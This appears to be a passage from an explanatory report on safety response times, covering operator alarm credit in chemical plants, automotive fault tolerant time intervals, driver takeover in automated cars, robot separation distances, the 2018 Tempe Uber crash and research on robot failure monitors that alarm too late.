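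The operator is usually the weakest part of this chain. HSE says that analysts typically assume a failure probability of 0.1 for an operator in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, it may be possible to reach 0.01, but no better. The equipment can also fail. If the operator fails one time in ten and the equipment one time in fifty, the chain fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98 = 0.118, which is a risk reduction of about 8.5. A plant that claims the full factor of 10 therefore needs operators who fail somewhat less than one time in ten. Bridges and Clark think this is possible, since they expect a failure probability of about 0.05 under ideal conditions and round it up to 0.1. A factor of 100 is much harder to defend because, on HSE's figures, even the best operators would achieve it only if the equipment never failed.

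Companies disagree about how much credit to take. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some allow none and others allow up to 100. It draws on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners by exida, a safety consultancy. Stauffer, in *Industry Benchmark Survey on Alarms as Safeguards and Independent Protection Layers (IPLs)*, gives the breakdown:

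| Risk reduction claimed for an operator's response | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Less than 10 | about 35% |
| 10 | 43% |

The remaining 12% or so presumably claim more than 10 or gave no figure. exida recruited respondents through its website, so they may care more about alarms than the industry as a whole. Stauffer suggests that the companies claiming less than 10 may be calculating the figure, which would fit the arithmetic above. Bridges and Clark say that the companies that allow no credit do so partly because it is hard to estimate how often people make mistakes.

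### Checking a claimed response

*Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?* reports that a disproportionate share of process accidents involved a required action that went wrong or came too late. Plants can check in several ways whether a claimed failure probability of 0.1 is realistic.

Bridges and colleagues start with expert judgement, accepting a failure probability of 0.1 without further calculation if the operator has at least 15 minutes, has explicit instructions, can respond without coordinating with others, and can see whether the action is working. Detection, decision and action must also fit within the time limit. If operators would notice the problem only on their four-hourly rounds, the plant should count at least four hours for detection. Bridges and colleagues allow 5 minutes for the decision on a simple unit and 10 on a complex one.

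The 10-minute figure comes from nuclear research published in 1983, which put control-room staff's chance of a correct diagnosis at 90% within 10 minutes and 99% within 40. If those odds apply to a chemical plant, the 10% chance of failing to make a complex diagnosis in 10 minutes equals the entire allowed failure probability of 0.1, leaving no allowance for a missed alarm or a stuck valve. Bridges and colleagues would reply that operators with a troubleshooting guide and regular practice need less diagnosis, and they say decisions about alarms of this kind normally take under a minute.

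Dow built a tool because its safety teams found it hard to judge how much credit an operator deserved. Stack and Delanoy describe it in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*. The team lists what the operator has to do, estimates the time required, including the decision and the action, and assigns weights to conditions that make mistakes more or less likely. It uses these to calculate how often the response would fail, and also rates the quality of the alarm. Dow designed the tool to take 15 minutes and to show whether one LOPA credit, a factor of 0.1, is viable. The results may suggest that more credit is possible, but the tool can't justify two credits. Bridges and colleagues, who have a competing method, object that Dow's tool doesn't correct for poor working conditions, although the weights that Stack and Delanoy describe seem to do so.

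The competing method starts from a failure probability of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for practice, time, stress, fatigue, procedures and so on. If an operator practises or performs the response *n* times a year, the practice factor is

(250 / *n*)^0.6 + 0.4 × (*n* / 1000)^2.

Practicing once a year gives a factor of about 27, which makes the failure probability 0.022. High stress doubles it, and so does the slight fatigue that Bridges and colleagues consider normal in the industry. The result is 0.088, just low enough for credit. If the operator has barely enough time, the probability rises tenfold to 0.88. Procedures that are at most 75% accurate, which they also consider normal, would instead multiply the 0.088 by 20. The result would exceed 1, so it can't be read as a probability. By this method, a typical plant would have to improve its procedures before it could credit its operators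 at all.

Timed drills give more direct evidence, and Bridges and colleagues prefer them. At three companies in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, someone such as a shift supervisor handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators completed 98 drills on 12 different responses without a failure. Their average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, and the time limits ranged from 10 to 30 minutes.

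If the 98 drills are comparable, they suggest a true failure rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. Bridges and colleagues advise doubling the failure rate to allow for the stress of a real event, which gives about 6%, still under the 10% limit for the credit. The evidence for any single response is much weaker, because some were drilled only five times. Operators who fail one time in five would still have a one-in-three chance of passing all five drills. The result therefore depends on treating similar responses as a group, as the three sites recommended.

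Grouping also makes drills manageable. Bridges suggests that a plant may need one drill per operator per alarm per year. With 20 operators and 30 credited alarms, that would be 600 drills a year, or 150 hours at 15 minutes each. Staff at the three sites thought testing 5% to 10% of the operator-alarm combinations might be enough, or 30 to 60 drills. The drills also reveal practical problems, such as a locked valve or a missing wrench.

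### False alarms and alarm floods

Each operator in the drills received a card identifying the alarm that had sounded, so the drills tested diagnosis only in part and did not test whether operators would notice the alarm among everything else on their screens. Stauffer, Sands and Strobhar, writing in Chemical Engineering Progress (2017), cite a study of 11 vessel overflows and conclude that most failures happen when operators detect or diagnose the problem. Much less often, they conclude, operators know what to do but turn the wrong valve.

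Noticing the alarm is hardest during an alarm flood, when one major upset, such as a power cut, sets off many alarms at once. More than 60% of respondents to a survey in Automation World's *How Serious Are You About Alarm Management?* said alarm overloads caused problems. Chemical Engineering Progress puts the failure rate of a badly performing alarm layer at up to 50%, at which point it no longer counts as a protection layer. If the operator in the vessel example failed half the time, the vessel would burst 0.0005 times a year, five times the rate in the analysis.

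Alarm floods also make an operator's responses less independent. If the same operator has to answer two alarms in the same flood, whatever makes him miss the first will probably make him miss the second, so crediting each alarm with a factor of 0.1 does not justify claiming 0.01 for the pair. Plants can reduce the load by automatically suppressing low-priority alarms for a set time. Chemical Engineering Progress estimates that this removes about 80% of the alarms in a flood if the plant has set its priorities correctly.

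According to Chemical Engineering Progress, operators stop relying on an alarm system once about 25% of its alarms are false, and training or discipline won't fix this because ignoring such a system is rational. This standard is hard to meet for alarms that guard against rare events. If a real fault occurs once every ten years and operators judge the alarm by its own record, about one false alarm every 30 years is enough to make a quarter of its alarms false.

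The main reason to involve a person is that they can recognise a false alarm. Bridges and colleagues argue that an operator can diagnose a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, and exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2018) notes that an automatic shutdown typically means lost production. An operator who gets a low-flow alarm, for example, can check the levels in neighbouring vessels to see whether the flow has really dropped.

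This benefit is in tension with the conditions for credit. The troubleshooting guides that Bridges and colleagues recommend include a step for checking whether the alarm is real, while under HSE's guidance the response should never vary. Checking takes time, and the operator may dismiss a real alarm as false. The tension is easier to manage if an automatic shutdown backs up the operator. Chambers's fuel tank has a separate switch above the alarm level that stops the flow, so it can still prevent an overflow if the operator wrongly dismisses the alarm. The heated vessel has no such switch, so after the same mistake only the relief valve is left to protect it.

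## How do vehicles and robots fit warning, slowing and stopping into the time before a collision?

A car at 50 km/h covers almost 14 metres a second, so a driver or a safety system may have only a second or two to prevent a collision. Car designers therefore rely on automatic systems to handle the faults that develop fastest. When a driver needs to take over from an automated system, the system can keep control until the driver is ready. Designers can also limit the car's speed, which gives people and machines more time to respond. Some test vehicles instead depend on an attentive person behind the wheel, and one of them killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

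### The fault tolerant time interval

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. It is the automotive version of process safety time. A safety mechanism is fast enough if

fault detection time + fault reaction time < FTTI.

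The detection time runs from the fault to its detection, and the reaction time runs from there until the vehicle reaches a safe state.

nvdungx, in *ISO26262*, a blog post for designers, gives the example of a speedometer that suddenly shows the wrong speed. The wrong reading takes 0.02 seconds to reach the display. The driver sees it about 0.5 seconds later and brakes hard, which is a hazardous event because another car may be close behind. The FTTI is therefore 0.52 seconds. Suppose the car needs 0.2 seconds to detect the wrong reading and 0.15 seconds to blank the display. The total is 0.35 seconds, which leaves a margin of 0.17 seconds.

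Nobody could read a warning and respond to it in half a second. ISO 26262 does give drivers some credit earlier, when engineers rate each hazard. If most drivers could keep control of the car after a particular fault, the equipment has to meet less demanding requirements.

Some vehicles can't reach a safe state within the FTTI. If the power steering fails on a motorway, the car can't get to the hard shoulder in half a second. ISO 26262 allows for this with emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps the vehicle safe until it can reach a safe state. A second steering motor might take over while the car slows down and warns the driver to pull over. The second motor has to take over before the FTTI runs out, and the car has to stop somewhere safe before the time allowed for emergency operation runs out.

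Emergency operation needs a time limit because the second motor has no backup. If such a motor fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails during a 10-minute drive to a safe place is about 1 in 60,000. Over 10 hours of driving, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Ten minutes is long enough for a driver to notice a warning and pull over, so emergency operation can make a human response useful even when the FTTI is far too short for the driver to respond.

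### When does the hazardous event begin?

Engineers can record exactly when a fault starts, but they usually judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins, according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024). ISO 26262 calls for engineers to identify the fault tolerant time interval (FTTI) and divide it up, but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019).

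The choice of hazardous event can change the result a lot. In the speedometer example, nvdungx calculates that a car 10 metres behind would hit the braking car after another 2.1 seconds if its driver did nothing. An engineer who counted the collision as the hazardous event, instead of the sudden braking, would get an FTTI of 2.6 seconds instead of 0.52. Even 0.52 seconds may be too long, because the FTTI is supposed to be a minimum and nvdungx uses a normal time for glancing at the display. A driver who was already looking at it could brake sooner.

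For trucks, Jones, Awowede and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Risk Tolerances and Simple Kinematics to Quantify Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, propose starting from a distance. Engineers agree how far a truck may travel because of a malfunction, measure how it moves in an experiment that simulates the hazard, and calculate how long it takes to cover that distance. Suppose a parked truck starts to accelerate by itself at 2 m/s². The time it takes is

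√(2 × permitted distance ÷ acceleration),

so a permitted distance of 1 metre gives an FTTI of 1 second, and 25 centimetres gives half a second. People can still disagree about the distance, but it is much easier to discuss whether a truck may roll 25 centimetres than to discuss when a situation becomes hazardous.

The later method, from 2024, covers more complicated traffic. A computer gives each moment a collision-hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and road conditions. Engineers introduce a fault in a test vehicle or a simulation and measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold. They repeat this for many driving situations, and the shortest time is the FTTI. The result depends on the chosen threshold and on which situations the engineers include. If they leave out the worst situation, the FTTI will be too long.

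### Handover to a driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else, such as using a built-in screen. The rules originally limited these systems to 60 km/h and now allow up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and switches off whatever the driver was using on the built-in screens. It has to keep driving while it waits. The table shows what happens at 130 km/h if the driver never responds, assuming the car holds its speed during the wait and then brakes at the normal limit of 4 m/s².

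| Seconds since the demand | What the car does | Metres travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Asks the driver to take over | 0 |
| 4, at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | 144 |
| 10, at the earliest | Starts to stop by itself, with hazard lights on | 361 |
| 19 | Comes to a standstill | 524 |

The regulation calls the automatic stop a minimum risk manoeuvre. If the handover is planned, for example at a motorway exit, the car has to request it early enough to stop before the exit without the driver's help. On the assumptions in the table, that means at least 524 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres would be enough. If something unexpected, such as heavy rain or a missing lane marking, requires a handover, the car has to request it as soon as it detects the problem.

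The driver gets almost no credit for preventing a collision during this time. The car must handle any emergency itself, braking as hard as necessary if it is about to hit something. A driver who needs 15 seconds can still take over while the car is stopping. In the nuclear example, operators who take too long lose the plant, because nothing else will start the cooling.

Drivers who respond slowly are still a problem, because the car may have to stop in its own lane. The regulation requires it to stop in the place that minimises risk, such as the hard shoulder, but some cars can't change lanes by themselves, and there may be no gap in the traffic. A car stopped on a motorway is not in a safe state, so the risk depends partly on how often drivers fail to respond. This is one reason to measure how long they take.

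Drivers also have less protection after a severe failure, such as a loss of the power supply or a brake fault. The car may then begin stopping immediately instead of waiting 10 seconds. Because it may no longer be able to meet the other requirements, the regulation requires only that it aim to hand over control safely. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures would trigger an immediate stop. These failures should be very rare, but a quick driver could help most when they happen.

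The car also has to keep checking that someone is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It also monitors signs such as blinking, movement or use of the controls. If it detects fewer than two kinds of sign in 30 seconds, it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't react within 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep could therefore go 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds before the car starts to stop, or about 2 kilometres at 130 km/h. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive itself safely for that long.

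To take over, the driver has to hold the wheel while also steering, braking, accelerating or showing signs of attention, such as looking at the road. Grabbing the wheel in surprise isn't enough. This makes the car less likely to hand over to someone who has just woken up and doesn't yet know what is happening.

The time limits appear to be unchanged since 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes an amendment, since adopted, that mainly restricts when these cars may change lanes. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a further amendment that would exempt cars whose lane-keeping system has approval under the separate UN regulation on automated driving systems, so the 10 seconds would no longer automatically apply to them.

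### Stopping distance

A vehicle travels at full speed until its brakes start to work, and then slows down. Its stopping distance is

speed × total delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking).

The table is based on an assumed total delay of 1.5 seconds, which includes noticing the hazard, deciding to brake and waiting for the brakes to respond. The assumed deceleration is 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

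| Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 5.0 m | 17.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 13.8 m | 34.6 m |
| 100 km/h | 41.7 m | 55.1 m | 96.8 m |

Slowing down is a form of throttling, and it helps in two ways. The vehicle covers less ground during the delay, and it needs much less room to brake, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose a child steps into the road 25 metres ahead. The time available for the driver to respond is

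(distance ahead − braking distance) ÷ speed,

which is 0.8 seconds at 50 km/h and 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h. Reducing the speed by 40% triples the time available.

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would therefore stop with 7.5 metres to spare at 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, the same driver would start braking only 4 metres before the child and hit them at about 42 km/h. A safety case could credit this driver at the lower speed but not at the higher one. Throttling can make an inadequate human response adequate, and it costs less than trying to make people react faster, although everyone's journey takes longer.

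### Separation distance for machines and robots

A factory can keep people far enough from a dangerous machine that it always stops before they reach it. ISO 13855, the international standard on where to place protective devices around machinery, uses the rule

minimum distance = approach speed × total stopping time + allowance.

The minimum distance between the sensor's detection point and the danger is the person's approach speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus an allowance for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them. The total stopping time runs from the moment the sensor detects the person to the moment the machine stops. Someone on foot approaches at 1.6 metres a second. If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the machine takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and the allowance is 0.85 metres, the sensor has to detect people at least 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65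 metres from the danger.

The rule assumes that people keep walking towards the machine at the same speed, and gives no credit for the chance that they hear an alarm or step back. Factories need to keep measuring how long a machine takes to stop, because the required distance depends on it. If worn brakes increased the stopping time from 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, the distance would have to grow to 2.45 metres, and a sensor left in its original place would detect people too late for the machine to stop before they reached it.

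A robot that moves towards the person needs more space because the distance it travels also counts. Suppose the same figures apply to a robot moving at 1 metre a second. It travels 0.1 metres before it begins to brake and 0.2 metres while braking, so the required distance rises to 1.95 metres. The robot can work closer to people if it moves more slowly. At a quarter of that speed, with the same braking rate, it stops 0.1 seconds after it begins to brake, and the required distance falls to about 1.2 metres.

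These calculations assume that the machine is safe once it stops. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no single response is always safe. A robot that stops suddenly while balancing may fall over, and one that is carrying a load or physically supporting a person may hurt someone. The robot may need to put the load down or move to a stable position first. Total stopping time should include the time this takes, so a figure based on an emergency stop may be too short.

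Robots controlled by large AI models have a further source of delay. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that people and objects keep moving while a robot computes what to do, so its plan can be out of date before it starts to move. If the model takes half a second, someone walking nearby moves 0.8 metres. However, Gao and colleagues note that slow planning can work alongside fast corrections. It makes sense to leave the stop to a fast, simple sensor circuit, which doesn't have to wait for the model or a human supervisor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection if the problem is detected too late, or if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act.

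### Remote staff and lost connections

A vehicle with no one at the wheel may still have a person watching it remotely. *Remote operation of CAVs*, a report by the British transport research company TRL, divides this work into remote assistance and remote control, a difference that matters a great deal for timing.

In remote assistance, the vehicle does all the driving. *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, from Australia's National Transport Commission, gives the example of a vehicle that meets an obstacle it can't deal with. The assistant may plot a way around it or confirm a route the vehicle has proposed. The vehicle can wait a minute for an answer if it has found a safe place to do so. A safety case can therefore credit the assistant with getting the vehicle moving again, and the vehicle's own monitors and automatic stop with preventing collisions.

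A remote driver has to prevent collisions even though the connection adds a delay to the driver's own reaction time. At 50 km/h, every tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and the command to brake takes another 0.1, a car that would otherwise stop in 34.6 metres needs 38.8.

Since March 2025, Switzerland has required live human monitoring of vehicles with no driver on board. According to the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, the operator has to be in Switzerland, and the minimum requirements cover the connection and the operator's workstation and qualifications, among other things. But watching a vehicle live doesn't guarantee that the operator can respond within a second or two. A safety case that relied on the operator to respond that quickly would still need evidence of the total delay, including the delay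 from the connection.

A remotely driven vehicle also needs a planned response if the connection fails. Many designs brake immediately to a standstill. In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) tested this response in hundreds of simulated scenarios based on real traffic and found high collision rates in cities for any immediate, substantial braking to a standstill. Rates on real roads may differ, but simple arithmetic makes the problem plausible.

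Suppose a remotely driven car loses its connection at 50 km/h, with another car 14 metres behind. It brakes at 7 m/s², and the driver behind brakes just as hard after 1.5 seconds. The driver behind needs a gap equal to speed times the delay, or 21 metres, so the cars collide. The original text of Regulation 157, reproduced by Lexploria, similarly calculates the distance an automated car must keep from the car in front by multiplying the automated car's speed by a minimum time gap.

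If the remotely driven car brakes at only 2 m/s², the driver behind has enough time to avoid hitting it. But the car then takes 48 metres to stop instead of 14, with nobody watching the road ahead. Gentle braking is safe only if the car can detect obstacles with its own sensors and brake harder when it does. A remotely driven car therefore needs some ability to drive itself, even if a person normally does all the driving.

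The car must also determine when the connection has failed. If it waits for half a second without a signal, it travels another 7 metres at 50 km/h before it responds. A shorter wait would reduce that distance but cause more unnecessary stops when the signal drops out briefly, and each of those stops could cause a collision.

One way to avoid relying on the connection is to put someone in the driver's seat. The City of Detroit (2024) published a risk assessment for a shared car that a remote operator would move between a parking space and a charger. A trained safety driver sits in the car whenever the operator is driving it and can immediately override the operator, so the safety driver can still brake if the connection is slow or fails. This is a good setup for a trial, but a successful result may be partly due to the safety driver. A fleet without safety drivers would have to show that its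 on-board systems can do the same job.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and cameras. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

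| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and doesn't predict that she will cross the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects something partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
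| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent, but suppresses braking for 1 second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has taken over | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

Uber's system detected the pedestrian early but took 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and so couldn't predict her path. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

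Uber had added the 1-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over. But the car didn't alert her when the delay began. The alarm sounded 5.4 seconds after the first detection, which left her 0.2 seconds to respond. In practice, Uber was relying on her to notice the pedestrian without help from the system.

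The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable in a system that is still under development and prone to errors. Its main objection was that, after the one-second suppression, the car was designed to brake hard only if this would prevent the collision. If a collision was unavoidable within the system's braking limits, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

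A rough estimate from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the 1-second delay before braking would have achieved little by itself. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph (70 km/h). In police tests at the site, the car braked at an average of 9 m/s², which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had worked instantly. Uber limited the system to 7 m/s², which would have required about 27 metres, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up. With both limits, braking without the delay would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to about 37 km/h.

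An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve on a lit street 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that the driver could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. This limit is cautious because it seems to subtract the car's 2.1-second stopping time from the time to impact, although a braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time as one that keeps its speed. A calculation based on distance gives about 2.6 seconds. A driver with a total delay of 1.5 seconds would have had a margin of 0.4 seconds on the NTSB's figure and 1.1 seconds on the distance-based one.

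The safety driver reacted about a second after she looked up, which isn't slow, but she had already lost time by looking down. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards it. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap. A driver who isn't watching for a third of the journey is unlikely to deserve even the tenfold credit that chemical plants commonly give an operator, especially if the system doesn't warn her.

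Uber could have discovered this before the crash from the cameras pointing at its safety drivers, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the videos. In autumn 2017, Uber had also gone from two people per car to one, which allowed it to test more cars. It had given the remaining driver a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events, but the tablet couldn't replace a second person watching the road.

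The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The agency also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to an automated system that usually works. Research in several industries has found that people are worse at noticing failures when they are rare. This driver had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode.

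Because of complacency, a person may deserve less credit as the system improves. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 trips and the safety driver misses one mistake in ten, leaving one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 trips. If the system improves to make a tenth as many mistakes but the driver now misses half of them, there is one uncorrected mistake in 20,000 trips. The risk has halved, but a safety case based on the old miss rate would put it at one in 100,000.

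The car also had an automatic braking system from Volvo, its manufacturer, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had done nothing, the car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but an independent test on a closed track also found that the system would avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

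The warning alone might not have been enough, because after allowing for the braking distance, the driver would have had about 1.3 seconds to respond, slightly less than the 1.5 seconds assumed earlier. Automatic braking could start later and still work because it didn't require a person to look up and understand the warning first.

Uber changed the car and the driver's job before it resumed testing in December 2018. It kept Volvo's system on, removed the 1-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also lowered the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph (72 to 40 km/h). At 25 mph, a driver coming out of the same curve would have had about 6 seconds to start braking, instead of 2.6.

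## How long do detection and human response take in practice?

Drivers of automated cars take about 2.7 seconds on average to start taking over, but some take several times as long, and many get even closer to the car ahead before their braking takes effect. Automated monitors also add delay. In a large test on simulated robots, every monitor raised most of its alarms too late to be useful. A safety case needs separate figures for the monitor's delay and the person's, because reducing one, for example by improving a sensor or hiring more reviewers, does not reduce the other.

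### Alarms that come too late

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether alarms come early enough to help a failing robot. The robots were simulated arms controlled by AI models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. A monitor watched each attempt at a task and raised an alarm if it judged that the robot was failing.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used the simulator to save the robot's state every 8 or 10 steps, then return to that point and have the robot try again. They ran 128,340 of these restarts from 1,562 attempts, 262 of which had failed. They restarted the robot at least four times from each tested point, with small random disturbances, and estimated its chance of finishing the task in the time left. They called a point recoverable if a cautious estimate of this chance was at least 50%. An alarm is too late if it comes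 after the last recoverable point.

That point depends on what happens after the alarm. The table covers 66 failures of one robot model under difficult conditions, in attempts that ended after 220 steps.

| Response | Failures with a recoverable point | Median last recoverable point |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Pause, let go of any object, pull back and try again | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |

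A better response therefore gave the monitor more time, but 32 of the 66 attempts would have failed with either response. Under some other conditions, the scripted recovery did worse than carrying on. In one set of 51 failures, 50 had a recoverable point when the run carried on, but only 43 did when it followed the script.

If the robot carried on as before, each monitor's alarm came too late in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable point. This is partly because the last recoverable point often comes early. For one of the two robot models, an alarm at a random time would also have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. The late alarms are therefore strong evidence that a safety case can't assume an alarm will come in time, though only weak evidence that the monitors are badly designed.

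These results come from simulations in which every failure was a timeout, so the exact shares may not apply to real robots that drop or break things. The scripted recovery also started immediately. A person would take time to respond, so the alarm would need to come even earlier.

### Accurate monitors that don't help

Researchers often rate a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues showed that a counter that tracked only how long the robot's attempt had lasted achieved 1.000, because every failure lasted the full 220 steps and the successes ended sooner. But the counter identifies a failure only when the time has run out.

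One of the real monitors measured how long it had been since the robot's hand last moved appreciably. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole attempts, but only 0.637 when it used just the early part of each attempt. In a safety case, the higher figure would show how well the monitor recognises failures in hindsight.

A monitor can also do more harm than good through false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated what would happen if each alarm stopped the robot and made it start again. They set the penalty for each reset at one unit and for a typical successful attempt at a tenth of a unit. On their figures, about 14 of 100 attempts fail, and the same monitor catches 12 of them, but so late that stopping them saves only about 1.1 units in total. It also interrupts about 6 of the 86 attempts that would have succeeded, which adds about 1.2 units each, or 7.8 in total, so the robot would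 do better without the monitor.

This monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 1% to break even, but its rate was 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would need a rate of no more than about 3%. Across all the real monitors, the usual measures of accuracy and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases, but none of the 15 cost comparisons showed that a monitor was better than never intervening. With a less reliable robot, which failed more often, one monitor did save money in three of six tests.

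These losses include only time and resets. If a failure could injure someone, it would be worth tolerating many more false alarms, provided that the true ones came before the injury. But someone has to spend time answering each false alarm, and the number of false alarms can be hard to predict. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set one monitor's threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful attempts, but the false alarm rate averaged 26.5% on new attempts.

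### How quickly drivers take over

Much of the evidence on human delay comes from experiments in which an automated car returns control to its driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured takeover time from the warning, or from the event if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and averages for particular conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

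The table gives the average difference when researchers changed one condition and kept the others the same. Rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time before the deadline | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic* | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
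| Warning instead of no warning | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual warning* | −1.41 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Driver can anticipate the takeover* | −0.54 s |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more warning. They may sensibly use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. According to *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), each extra second of warning generally adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover time, so 10 more seconds of warning would still increase the margin by 7 to 8 seconds.

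Distraction delays drivers' responses most when it occupies their hands. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect from listening tasks or mentally demanding ones, although *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that researchers still disagree about distraction and that complex tasks generally slow responses. A car that follows Regulation 157 can switch off its own screens but can't make the driver put down a phone.

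The averages don't show how much individual drivers differ, but the spread can be roughly estimated. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean takeover time was typically about 12% higher than the median, a sign of a long tail of slow responses. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with this property and a mean of 2.72 seconds, one driver in 20 takes longer than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 takes longer than 7.4. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers 7 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026). On this estimate, about one driver in 70 would not have started to act by then.

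The real tail of response times is probably worse than the reported averages suggest, because they left out some participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much time is safe, since accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Even awake drivers vary a lot when nothing is urgent. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports that Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

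### From first movement to regained control

Takeover time ends when the driver begins to act, which can be well before the car is safe. Liang and colleagues point out that researchers disagree on what counts as beginning to act. Some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel, which can happen by reflex before the driver understands the situation. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake by more than 10%.

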